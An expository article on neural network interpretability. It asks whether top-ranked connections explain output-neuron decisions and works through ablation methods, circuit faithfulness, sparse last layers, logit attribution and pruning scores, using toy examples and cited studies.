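# Do the most important connections in a trained neural network explain the decisions of its output neurons?

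## Connections, output neurons and what would count as an explanation

An artificial neural network is a function that turns one set of numbers into another by passing them through layers of simple units, often called neurons. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it. A training procedure sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them in small steps until the network's outputs are mostly right. Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect every weight, but a list of millions or billions of numbers doesn't explain why the network labelled one photograph a dog or continued one sentence with "Mary".

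An obvious way to shorten the list is to keep only the most important connections. Bulín and Šmídl (2017), in *Insight of Neural Network by Removing Synapses*, hoped that rules would emerge once only the important parts of a network remained. Researchers have since devised many ways of ranking connections by importance. Much of this work is based on the idea that the top-ranked connections explain why one output neuron had the highest output.

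### How a small classifier reaches a decision

The network that Bulín and Šmídl pruned recognises handwritten digits. Its input is the 784 brightness values of a 28 by 28 pixel image. These feed 20 hidden units, which feed ten output neurons, one for each digit. Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, which makes 784 × 20 + 20 × 10 = 15,880 connections.

A hidden unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. A common choice of function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

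a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

The result, a, is the unit's activation on that input. Without the nonlinearity, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

An output neuron also takes a weighted sum, usually without the ReLU. The result is the logit, the score for that neuron's class. Softmax then converts the ten logits into probabilities that add up to one, but it preserves their order, so the network still chooses the class with the largest logit. Because the decision depends on how the logits compare, a connection can affect it by raising the chosen class's logit or by lowering another's.

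A toy network small enough to compute by hand shows the whole process. Suppose it only has to tell sevens from ones, and its two inputs are t, the ink in the top bar, and s, the ink in the stem. It has two hidden units, A and B, and seven connections:

- A = ReLU(2t + s)
- B = ReLU(s − 2t)
- logit for "seven" = A − B
- logit for "one" = 2B + 1.5

For a seven, t = 1 and s = 1. Then A = 3, while B's sum is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The logits are 3 for "seven" and 1.5 for "one", so the network predicts "seven", with a softmax probability of about 82%. For a one, t = 0 and s = 1. Both hidden units have activation 1, and the logits are 0 for "seven" and 3.5 for "one", so the network predicts "one".

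Modern language models are mostly transformers, which also run on weights and activations but have a different layout. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP, a small network with one hidden layer that works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that both kinds of component read from the stream and add their output back to it, so the stream at any layer is the original input plus everything that earlier components have written. A final set of weights turns the stream into one logit for each possible next token. LayerNorm complicates this sum because it divides the stream by its standard deviation before a component reads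 it, so each contribution changes the scale of all the others. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that nearly all large language models of this type contain LayerNorm, and that it makes their components more interdependent. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes a common workaround, which is to treat the standard deviation as a constant. This leaves the output for any one input unchanged, but it hides how a change in one component would affect the scaling of the rest.

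Every component in a transformer can use the output of every earlier one, so researchers often draw the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs and whose edges run from each component to the later ones. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers often study, has 144 heads and 12 MLPs. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of its graph with roughly 32,500 edges. Each edge carries a list of numbers that passes through entire matrices of weights on arrival, not through a single weight. Results about edges in language models therefore can't be applied to single connections without further argument.

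### One decision, one task or the whole network

Someone who asks why a network classified an image as a seven may want to know what led to that one decision, how the network recognises sevens in general, or how it works on any input. An answer to one of these questions may not answer the others.

A circuit is a subset of nodes or edges that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a single query from circuits for a task. They explain that researchers usually find a task circuit by averaging importance scores over a set of examples. Averaging removes noise, but *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that pooling examples can mix several mechanisms into one circuit that describes none of them well.

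A task's circuit matches the circuit for a single example much more closely when the circuits are made of large parts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) took 1,000 examples of each of six tasks and, for each example, picked out the top 10% of a model's parts by importance. The parts that recurred in at least half of a task's examples formed the task's circuit. When the parts were whole heads and MLPs, the recurring ones made up a median of 88.6% of an example's circuit. When the parts were single neurons inside the MLPs, the figure was 3.9%, so the task's circuit omits nearly all the neurons that scored highly for a typical example.

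Generalizing from a single case to the task is no safer. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit may agree with the full model on one input by coincidence and compute a quite different function on all other inputs. An explanation of the whole network would have to cover every input, including untested ones. Why an output neuron had the highest activation seems to be a question about a single decision, but most of the relevant experiments study tasks.

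### Three ways to take a part away

Researchers use ablation to find out what part of a network contributes. They replace the part's activation with another value and observe how the output changes. The three main kinds of ablation differ in the replacement value. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the part's average activation over many inputs, and interchange ablation, also known as resampling or activation patching, uses the part's activation on another input.

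In the toy network, we can ablate hidden unit A when the input is the image of a seven. Averaging replaces A's activation with its mean over one image of a seven and one image of a one, while interchange replaces it with A's activation on the image of a one.

| Replacement for A | Value of A | Logit for "seven" | Logit for "one" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | seven |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | one |
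| Mean | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | seven |
| Interchange | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | one |

The decision depended on A under zero and interchange ablation, but not under mean ablation. These results are consistent because each method tests a different change to A. Zero ablation tests what would happen if A contributed nothing, mean ablation if it carried no information about which image this was, and interchange ablation if it behaved as it does for an image of a one.

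Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give reasons for preferring some replacements to others. Zero is an arbitrary value that a part may never take in normal use, and it can push the rest of the model into states it wasn't trained to handle. Averages and values from other inputs keep the model nearer its usual range and remove only the information that varies between inputs. In one of their examples, GPT-2 small should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Researchers take replacement activations from a sentence of the same form about Gary, Nora and Naomi, which removes the information about which name comes next but keeps the information that a name should.

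The choice of ablation can make a large practical difference. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation was so disruptive that the circuit needed more components to maintain performance. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested a well-known circuit of 26 attention heads for the John-and-Mary task. They scored it by how much of the model's lead for the right name it preserved, relative to a model with everything ablated. The same heads scored 0.956 with means in place of the other heads' outputs and 0.644 with values from the three-name sentences.

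Researchers must also choose where to intervene. Replacing a node's output changes what every later component receives, while replacing the signal on one edge changes what only one component receives. Miller and colleagues count six such choices, and no two of the seven earlier studies they compared made all six the same way.

### Sufficient, necessary, fidelity and faithfulness

A circuit is **sufficient** if it reproduces the behaviour when everything else is ablated. Sufficiency always depends on the values that replace the ablated parts. In the toy network, A and its connections are sufficient for the seven if B is replaced with zero, because B was already zero. If B is instead given the value it takes on a one, the logit for "seven" is 2 and the other is 3.5, so the network no longer outputs "seven".

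A circuit is **necessary** if the behaviour fails when the circuit is ablated. If two keys open the same door, either is sufficient and neither is necessary. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers often patch a set of components, see the behaviour change, and call the set *the* mechanism, although the experiment has established neither necessity nor uniqueness. Removing any large part of a network tends to impair its performance, so a test of necessity needs a control. Li and Subramani compare the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random set of the same size and composition.

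**Fidelity** is how closely a circuit's outputs match those of the full network. It differs from doing the task well, because a circuit with high fidelity also reproduces the network's wrong answers. On the John-and-Mary task, under mean ablation, Zhang and colleagues found that their circuits agreed with GPT-2 small on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Most of these circuits would therefore do little to explain the model's errors.

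**Faithfulness** is whether the circuit computes its outputs in the same way as the full network. One person may work out 6 × 7 by adding sevens, and another may recite it from memory. They would give the same answer for this and every other product, but a description of the first person's method would be wrong for the second. Similarly, a circuit with perfect fidelity may still compute its outputs differently from the full network.

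The literature uses "faithfulness" and "fidelity" inconsistently. Miller and colleagues distinguish the two, but measure faithfulness through fidelity because outputs are what one can compare. Many papers simply call the resulting score "faithfulness". Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, object that ablation changes the inputs to the remaining parts, so a circuit may score highly because it works well with the replacement values rather than because it does what the intact model does.

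### The argument in six premises

People who cite the top-ranked connections as the reason for a decision seldom write out their argument. It needs something like the following to succeed.

1. **Each connection has a definite importance for a given decision.** There is a fact about how much a weight mattered, and a good score measures it. Otherwise "the most important connections" means one list under one method and another list under the next, and the explanation depends on a choice the researcher made before looking at the network.

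2. **A small set of the important connections is both sufficient and necessary.** If the set is insufficient, something outside it helped to produce the result. If it is unnecessary, the network would have made the same decision without it, and "because of these connections" claims too much. And if only a very large set passes both tests, the ranking has hardly shortened the list.

3. **The set is unique, or nearly so.** Chen and colleagues call the corresponding assumption about circuits the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis, and argue that much of the field relies on it without saying so. Should several sets with little in common pass the same tests, a method that returns one of them has found *an* account of the decision, and the reason it found that one may lie in the search.

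4. **The connections do in the whole network what they do in isolation.** Researchers test a set with everything else ablated, but the decision took place with everything else running. If the set behaves differently in the two settings, the tests describe a smaller network that someone has cut out of the original.

5. **People can read what the connections do.** *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that a faithful circuit can be too large to understand. A table of 500 weights might be accurate in every entry and still leave its reader unable to say why the seven won. It would be a compressed copy of the computation, useful perhaps for running it cheaply.

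6. **The single weight is the right unit.** The same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, according to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), and under superposition a network stores more features than it has units, so that features share weights. If the meaningful parts are larger patterns spread over many weights, ranking connections is a bit like ranking the letters of a sentence by their importance to what it means.

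These premises depend on one another. Nearly all the evidence that a small set of connections is sufficient comes from running the set in isolation, so any doubt about whether connections behave the same way in isolation also applies to that evidence. Uniqueness matters less, since a set that is one of several could still be a true partial account of the decision. If the set isn't readable, the measurements still hold, but they don't serve their purpose of explaining the decision.

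## The connections that feed an output neuron directly

The premise that each connection has a definite importance is at its strongest in the last layer. With no nonlinearity after the weighted sum, an output neuron's logit is simply

z_c = b_c + Σⱼ w_cj hⱼ

where hⱼ is the activation of hidden unit j, w_cj is the weight of its connection to output neuron c, and b_c is the bias. Each incoming connection contributes w_cj hⱼ, and the contributions and the bias add up to the logit exactly. Oh (2025), in *A method for explaining individual predictions in neural networks*, gives a small case in which three inputs contribute 0.6, 4 and −1.2 to an output of 3.4. Oh also proposes dividing each contribution by the total. That makes the second input's share 118%, so these shares aren't fractions of a whole in the ordinary sense.

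Activations change from one input to the next, while the weights stay fixed. A connection with a large weight contributes nothing when the unit it comes from has an activation of zero, so ranking connections by weight can give a different order from ranking them by contribution.

### A decision is a comparison

Knowing what made up a logit doesn't yet tell us why it was the largest. For that we have to subtract a rival's logit:

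z_A − z_B = (b_A − b_B) + Σⱼ (w_Aj − w_Bj) hⱼ

Suppose three hidden units have activations 2, 0.5 and 1. Their connections to output neuron A have weights 1.2, 3 and 0.5, and their connections to output neuron B have weights 1.5, 0 and 0.5. Both output neurons have zero bias.

| Hidden unit | Activation | Contribution to A | Contribution to B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.4 | 3.0 | −0.6 |
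| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Logit | | 4.4 | 3.5 | +0.9 |

A's logit is 0.9 higher than B's, so A wins. The largest contribution to A's logit, 2.4, comes from unit 1, but unit 1 raises B's logit by even more. A wins because of unit 2. If we set unit 2 to zero, B wins by 3.5 to 2.9, while setting unit 1 to zero widens A's lead to 1.5 (2.0 to 0.5).

Cutting only the connection from unit 1 to A gives a different result. A's logit drops to 2.0, B's stays at 3.5, and B wins. The top-ranked connection therefore passes a test of necessity, even though unit 1 as a whole worked against A, because unit 1 still feeds B after the cut. Removing connections one at a time can thus be misleading about why A won, even when every contribution is exact.

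The answer also depends on which output neuron the winner is compared with. If we add an output neuron C with weights 0.2, 3 and 0.5, its logit is 2.4. A beats C by 2.0, and all of that lead comes from unit 1, because unit 2 contributes 1.5 to both. So unit 1 explains why A beat C, even though unit 2 explains why A beat B. In a network with a thousand classes, the winner can be compared with 999 other output neurons, though the comparison with the runner-up is usually the most interesting.

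Another reason to prefer differences is that they determine how probable one class is relative to another. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) points out that the difference between two logits equals the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. A's lead of 0.9 makes it about 2.5 times as probable as B, whatever the other classes' logits are. A single logit has no such meaning, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. For example, if we subtracted 1.2 from the weight of unit 1's connection to every output neuron, all the probabilities would stay the same on every input. A's top-ranked connection would then have a weight of zero and contribute nothing, but the differences in the last column of the table would not change.

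### Last layers small enough to read

An exact account of an output neuron's decision can still be far too long. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 2,048 units in its last hidden layer. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, about two million connections link those units to the output neurons. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) fitted a new last layer with far fewer connections and left the rest of the network unchanged.

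They used a statistical method called the elastic net, which chooses weights to minimise the prediction error plus a penalty:

λ [ ½(1 − α) Σ w² + α Σ |w| ]

Penalizing the weights' absolute values drives many weights to exactly zero, while penalizing their squares helps strongly correlated features enter or leave together. The researchers fitted a series of layers, lowering the penalty's overall strength λ at each step so that more connections appeared. They then took the sparsest layer whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. On ImageNet, using only 20 to 30 features per class lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 72.2%.

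Wong and colleagues tested whether it is enough to read the largest weights of the original layer. They kept only the features with the largest weights, and then only the others. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Last layer | All features | Top features only | Other features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (top 10) | Dense | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| | Sparse | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
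| Ten kinds of scene (top 10) | Dense | 83.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 |
| | Sparse | 77.4 | 77.4 | 10.0 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (top 5) | Dense | 91.5 | 53.1 | 91.3 |
| | Sparse | 90.4 | 90.4 | 50.9 |

The most heavily weighted features explain the least in the dense sentiment classifier, where the top five alone do little better than chance and removing them barely affects performance. In the dense scene classifier, the top ten features are sufficient, but so are the remaining features without them. The top features come close to being both sufficient and necessary only in the sparse layers. Wong and colleagues ranked features by weight. Ranking them by their contribution on each image, or by the difference between two classes, might have worked better on the dense layers.

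They also tested whether people could use the sparse layers. Online workers saw pictures of five features that a layer used for an unnamed class, along with the weights, and picked which of three images the model would score highest for that class. The workers were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one. Guessing would give 33%. This shows that people could anticipate the model's scores for a class, which is a little less than understanding a particular decision.

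For over 30% of the sparse ImageNet model's errors, setting a single feature to zero corrected the answer. The researchers showed workers some misclassified images with the top feature for the predicted class and the top feature for the true class, without naming the classes. Workers judged that the predicted class's feature was present in 71% of the images, against 17% for a randomly chosen feature, and 60% of the time they thought it matched the image better than the true class's feature did. So in these cases, a short list of connections leads to a reason that a person can check against the image.

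Making a layer sparse creates a new model, however, which may reach its decisions for different reasons than the original. Wong and colleagues have one encouraging result. They studied a classifier of toxic comments that its developers had trained to stop treating mentions of religion, nationality and the like as signs of toxicity. In the sparse version, such words counted as strong evidence *against* toxicity. Appending "christianity" to comments that the sparse version had correctly labelled toxic changed its verdict 74% of the time. The same additions changed the original dense model's verdict 62% of the time, which nobody would have guessed from inspecting the dense layer.

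### Five connections per class

Later work cut the number of connections to about five per class, on the grounds that people can keep roughly that many things in mind at once. Using the elastic net alone to do this substantially lowers accuracy, because the features weren't trained to work in such small groups. The remedy is to choose the connections first and then retrain the earlier layers to suit them.

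In *Q-SENN*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) select 50 features and keep an average of five connections per class. They give each connection they keep the same strength, so a feature counts for a class, against it, or not at all. They then retrain the network with these connections fixed, choose the connections again, and repeat.

*QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) simplifies this further. Every weight is 0 or 1, there are no biases, every class has exactly five features, and no two classes have the same five. An optimisation program picks the features and assigns them to classes, favouring features that correlate with their classes, overlap little with one another and respond to a small area of the image. Each logit is the sum of five activations, so features that two classes share cancel out when we compare their logits. QPM's Rottweiler and Doberman have four features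 in common, and only the fifth, which responds to the head, separates them. The model mistook a Doberman for a Rottweiler in a photograph that didn't show the head.

Pairs that differ in a single feature are rare in QPM. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *CHiQPM*, therefore added a constraint that gives each class, on average, one such near neighbour. They compared the accuracy of all these models, with ResNet-50 as the underlying network:

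| Model | Connections per class | ImageNet | Bird species | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2,048 | 76.1% | 86.6% | 92.1% |
| Elastic net of Wong and colleagues, cut to five | 5 | 58.0% | 78.0% | 86.8% |
| Q-SENN | 5 (average) | 74.3% | 84.7% | 91.5% |
| QPM | 5 | 74.2% | 85.1% | 91.8% |
| CHiQPM | 5 | 75.3% | 85.3% | 91.9% |

The accuracy lost by using a last layer small enough to fit on an index card has thus fallen to about one percentage point. Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026), in *DINO-QPM*, eliminated this loss in one setting. They kept the weights of a large vision transformer fixed and trained a small network to turn its output into 50 features, of which each bird species uses five. This model identified 88.3% of the birds, compared with 87.9% for an ordinary last layer that used all 768 of the transformer's summary features. Brewer's blackbird and the rusty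 blackbird share four of their five features, and the model distinguishes them partly by the beak, as birdwatchers do.

I would not conclude from this that trained networks make their decisions with five connections.

Most of the increase in ImageNet accuracy from 58% to over 74% comes from choosing the features well and retraining the layers before them. The last layer has fewer connections because the earlier layers now do some of its computation, and those layers have as many connections as before.

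### Direct logit attribution

Transformers have a last layer of the same kind. The hidden units are the numbers in the final residual stream, 768 of them in GPT-2 small, and each possible next token has its own list of weights, one for each number. Researchers seldom look at those numbers one by one. Because the components add their outputs to the stream, they can regroup the same total by component:

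logit for token y = u_y · x₀ + Σ u_y · a + Σ u_y · m

Here u_y is the list of weights leading to token y, x₀ is the initial entry for the current token, each a is the output of one attention head, and each m is the output of one MLP. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. This method is called direct logit attribution. It treats the residual stream as a running sum, a view that later papers usually credit to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

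We can compare two outputs here too. To find out why GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John", we replace u_y with the difference between the two names' weights. We can also divide a head's contribution among the earlier tokens it drew information from, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) does. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this division to measure how much of a token's logit comes from each of two stretches of the prompt.

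The formula leaves out the final LayerNorm, which rescales the stream before the last weights multiply it. In a simplified example, the stream has two numbers and the normalisation divides it by its length. One component writes (3, 0) and another writes (0, 4), so the stream is (3, 4), its length is 5, and normalisation turns it into (0.6, 0.8). A token whose weights are (1, 0) gets a logit of 0.6, all of it from the first component. Without the second component, the stream would be (3, 0), its length would be 3, and the logit would be 1. The second component therefore lowers the logit by 0.4, although its own term in the sum is zero.

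*Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) uses the common workaround of treating the scale as a constant that multiplies every component's output. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses a rougher score that ignores the rescaling, and finds that ignoring it biases the results for heads in early layers.

The problem is milder if we only want to know which token won. The simple normalisation above divides every logit by the same positive number, so rescaling can change the size of a lead but can't reverse it. Full LayerNorm also adds learned constants after the division. These raise some tokens' logits by a fixed amount relative to others, so a change of scale can change which token wins.

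A second, larger gap is that direct logit attribution measures only a head's direct effect on the logits, which goes straight to the last weights. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, distinguishes this from the indirect effect, which passes through later layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* reports that layers 1 to 6 of a model made minimal or noisy contributions to its final decision, but the model may still have needed those layers, because later layers may have used their output.

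### Why the hidden units were active

The toy network that tells sevens from ones is small enough for us to see the same gap in full. Its "seven" output leads its "one" output by (A − B) − (2B + 1.5), which simplifies to A − 3B − 1.5. For the image of a seven, A is 3 and B is 0, so the lead is 1.5. In the last layer, A contributes 3, B contributes nothing, and the bias subtracts 1.5, which accounts for the whole lead.

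Yet the decision depended on B staying inactive. Ink in the top bar reaches B through a connection with weight −2, and if we cut that connection, B rises to 1 and "one" wins. This first-layer connection was therefore necessary for the decision, but it isn't in the list of contributions to the output neurons. Oh follows each input's share forward through the ReLU layers to the output and says that the network is "no longer a black box". But that requires a rule for dividing credit at each hidden unit, and there is more than one.

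The last layer's connections also don't show what its features detect. Wong and colleagues had to generate pictures and word clouds for each feature before anyone could interpret the connections. Even when only five features feed an output neuron, a single feature may stand for several things. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) examined QPM's features by grouping images according to which units in earlier layers were active. They found an average of 2.6 distinct concepts per feature in the bird model and 4.9 in the ImageNet model, where each feature serves 100 classes on average. The counts depend on the method. In a model trained on both birds and cars, the same procedure found 2.6 concepts per feature when it used the network's own activity and 14.6 when it used another vision model's descriptions of the images.

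It is harder to dispute that some features mix concepts. Some features in that model were used for both birds and cars, and the activity in earlier layers separated the two uses perfectly. If such a feature helps classify an image as a western gull, its connection to the "western gull" neuron has a weight of 1 regardless of which concept was present, so we have to look at the layers before the feature to learn which one it was.

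## How a connection's importance is scored

In the last layer, a connection contributes its weight times the activation it carries. In earlier layers, each signal passes through nonlinear units before it reaches an output neuron, so researchers need a rule to work out how much each connection mattered. They have devised many, which often give different results.

Some methods score a connection's role in one decision, and others score its role in general. In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, Koenen and Wright (2023) call the first kind of explanation local and the second global. A connection's contribution in the last layer is a local score, while its weight alone is a global one. Most pruning methods use global scores, but explaining why an output neuron won requires a local one.

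### Scores that use only the weights

The simplest score is the weight's magnitude, |w|. It takes almost no computation and works well for pruning. But it doesn't account for how strong the incoming signal is, what later layers do with it, or which output neuron we want to explain.

Two networks can compute the same function even though their weights have different magnitudes. Suppose a ReLU unit has one incoming connection with weight 0.5 and one outgoing connection with weight 4. For an input x, it passes on 4 × ReLU(0.5x), which equals 2 × ReLU(x). If we change the weights to 5 and 0.4, it passes on 0.4 × ReLU(5x), which also equals 2 × ReLU(x). The outgoing weight is the larger of the two before the change and the smaller after it, so we can't determine which ranking is right by testing the network's behaviour.

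Because ReLU(λz) = λ ReLU(z) for any positive λ, we can multiply all of a unit's incoming weights and its bias by λ and divide its outgoing weights by λ without changing the network's outputs. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) points out that this rescaling can also arbitrarily reorder units ranked by the variance of their activations, and proposes a score based on changes in the logits instead.

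Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues tested how rescaling affects pruning in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (2024). They trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, multiplied groups of its units by randomly chosen factors of 1, 128 or 4,096, and compensated in the next layer. They then removed the smallest weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. With 80% of the weights removed, accuracy was 66.5% without the rescaling and 15.8% with it. With 20% removed, the rescaling made hardly any difference.

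Nobody would rescale a network like this in practice. Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, which pushes a unit's weights towards similar sizes: if its two weights must have a product of 2, the penalty is lowest when both are about 1.41. Magnitudes in an ordinary trained network therefore aren't arbitrary, but they depend partly on which of many equivalent networks training produced, which has nothing to do with why one output neuron had the highest value.

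Multiplying the weights along a whole path from input to output avoids the problem, because λ cancels. Two older scores, usually named after Garson and Olden, use such products to rank the inputs of a network with one hidden layer. If w_ij is the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and v_jk is the weight from there to output k, the scores are:

- Olden: Σⱼ w_ij v_jk
- Garson: Σⱼ ( |w_ij v_jk| / Σᵣ |w_rj v_jk| ), rescaled so that the inputs' scores add up to one

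In the toy network that tells sevens from ones, the path from the top bar to "seven" through A has a product of 2, and the path through B has a product of (−2) × (−1) = 2, so the top bar's Olden score is 4. The stem's paths have products of 1 and −1, so its score is 0. Garson's method ignores the signs and gives the top bar 67% and the stem 33%. On the image of a seven, the stem supplies a third of A's activation and B is inactive. Olden's score of 0 for the stem is therefore misleading, because it subtracts the inactive path through B from the active path through A.

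Gonon and colleagues score a connection by multiplying the weights along each path through it and adding up the absolute values of these products. When they pruned 80% of the weights by this score, accuracy was 66.0% whether or not they had rescaled the network. SynFlow, from *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020), uses a similar score. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, feeds in an input of all ones, and multiplies each weight by the rate at which the sum of the logits changes with that weight. *A Unified Paths Perspective for Pruning at Initialization* (2021) points out that the input of all ones makes the score cover every path. A ReLU network's output on a real image depends only on the paths whose units are all active, and these vary from image to image.

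### Scores averaged over data

Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from around 1990, estimates how much the training loss would rise if we deleted a weight. The loss measures the network's errors over its training examples. For small changes δ to the weights, the change in loss is approximately

ΔL ≈ Σₖ gₖδₖ + ½ Σₖ Σₗ Hₖₗ δₖδₗ

where gₖ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight k, and the Hessian H is a table of its curvatures. As *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020) explains, the method assumes that training has converged, which makes the slopes zero, and that weights don't interact, which removes every term with k ≠ l. Deleting weight k means setting δₖ to −wₖ, so its score is

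sₖ = ½ Hₖₖ wₖ²

A small weight can therefore score highly if the loss curves steeply as that weight changes. Gonon and colleagues prove that rescaling doesn't change this score, because multiplying a weight by λ divides its curvature by λ². With the usual approximation of the curvatures, rescaling can change the score.

Optimal Brain Surgeon keeps the interactions and lets the remaining weights adjust to the deletion. Its score is

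sₖ = wₖ² / (2 [H⁻¹]ₖₖ)

and the best adjustment, which *S³* (2026) generalises to blocks of weights, is −wₖ/[H⁻¹]ₖₖ times column k of H⁻¹.

Suppose an output depends on two strongly correlated inputs through two weights of 1, and the Hessian has 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Optimal Brain Damage gives each weight a score of 0.5. Optimal Brain Surgeon gives each only 0.095, because it can compensate for deleting one weight by raising the other to 1.9. On XOR, where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that Optimal Brain Surgeon was better at finding the right weights to delete than Optimal Brain Damage or ranking weights by magnitude.

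That makes it more useful for pruning, but not necessarily for explanation. In the example, each connection supplies about half of the existing network's output. Its score is low because a modified network could work without it.

Computing curvatures for billions of weights is expensive. Wanda, from *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, uses a much cheaper score:

s_ij = |w_ij| × ‖xⱼ‖

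Here w_ij is the weight from unit j to unit i, and ‖xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of unit j's squared activations over a sample of text. Wanda compares only connections that lead to the same unit. It is closely related to Optimal Brain Damage. If we replace the training loss in Optimal Brain Damage with half the squared change in the receiving unit's weighted sum, the curvature is the sum of unit j's squared activations, and the score becomes half the square of Wanda's. Wanda therefore measures how much a connection affects the next unit, but not whether that unit affects the output.

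All these averages can understate the importance of a connection that matters only occasionally. If a connection is decisive for recognizing Dobermans but irrelevant to the other 999 ImageNet classes, its average effect will be small.

### Scores for one decision

To score connections for a single decision, let F be the winner's lead over a rival on one input. A first-order score multiplies each weight by the gradient of F:

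s = w × ∂F/∂w

In the last layer, this score equals the connection's contribution to the lead. In earlier layers, it estimates the effect of deleting the connection by extrapolating from a tiny change in its weight. SNIP, a method for pruning networks before training, uses the absolute value of the same product, with the loss on a batch of examples in place of F. After training, the average slope of the loss is close to zero for every weight, so we learn little from a signed average of the loss-based score, although the slopes on individual examples can still be large.

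Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, show that the product measures sensitivity to relative changes, so raising a weight by 1% changes the function by about 1% of the score. They used it to choose which weights to set to zero in several language models. Removing about 1,500 of the roughly three billion weights in Llama 3.2 3B brought its results on most of their benchmarks close to zero. When they removed 8,000 weights from Qwen3-4B by this score, the model responded to a word problem about a boy named Greg by repeating "Greg" over and over. It still solved the problem when they chose the same number of weights by magnitude alone or gradient alone.

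Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the chosen output's score and divides it among the connections, working backwards one layer at a time. Koenen and Wright give its simplest rule:

r_i←j = (xᵢ w_ij / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the share of the output already assigned to unit j, zⱼ is that unit's weighted sum including its bias, and r_i←j is the part of Rⱼ that goes to unit i over their connection. Each unit adds up the parts it receives, then divides the total among its own inputs in the same way.

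The method is usually used to score inputs, but each r is also a score for a connection. In a ReLU network, r equals the first-order score, because an active unit's share is its activation times the gradient of the output, and its activation equals zⱼ, so zⱼ cancels. Variants of the method divide the credit differently, and the network's behaviour doesn't determine which division is correct.

Direct ablation, with zero or by interchange, measures the change in F without extrapolating, but it needs a separate run of the network for every connection.

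Edge attribution patching is a faster approximation to interchange ablation. For a connection from unit i to unit j, the score is

s = w_ij (a′ᵢ − aᵢ) × ∂F/∂zⱼ

where aᵢ is the sending unit's activation on this input and a′ᵢ is its activation on the other one. Two forward passes and one backward pass score every connection at once. For the edges of a transformer, the product becomes a dot product of two lists.

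The table compares these scores in the toy network on the image of a seven, where the "seven" output leads the "one" output by 1.5. The last four columns give the size of the estimated or actual change in that lead. Attribution patching and interchange use the image of a one as the other input. The path column sums absolute products over both outputs, and Wanda's activations come from one image of each digit.

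| Connection | Weight | Paths | Wanda | Weight × gradient | Set to zero | Attribution patching | Interchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top bar → A | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stem → A | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Top bar → B | −2 | 6 | 2.0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Stem → B | 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A → "seven" | 1 | 3 | 3.2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| B → "seven" | −1 | 3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
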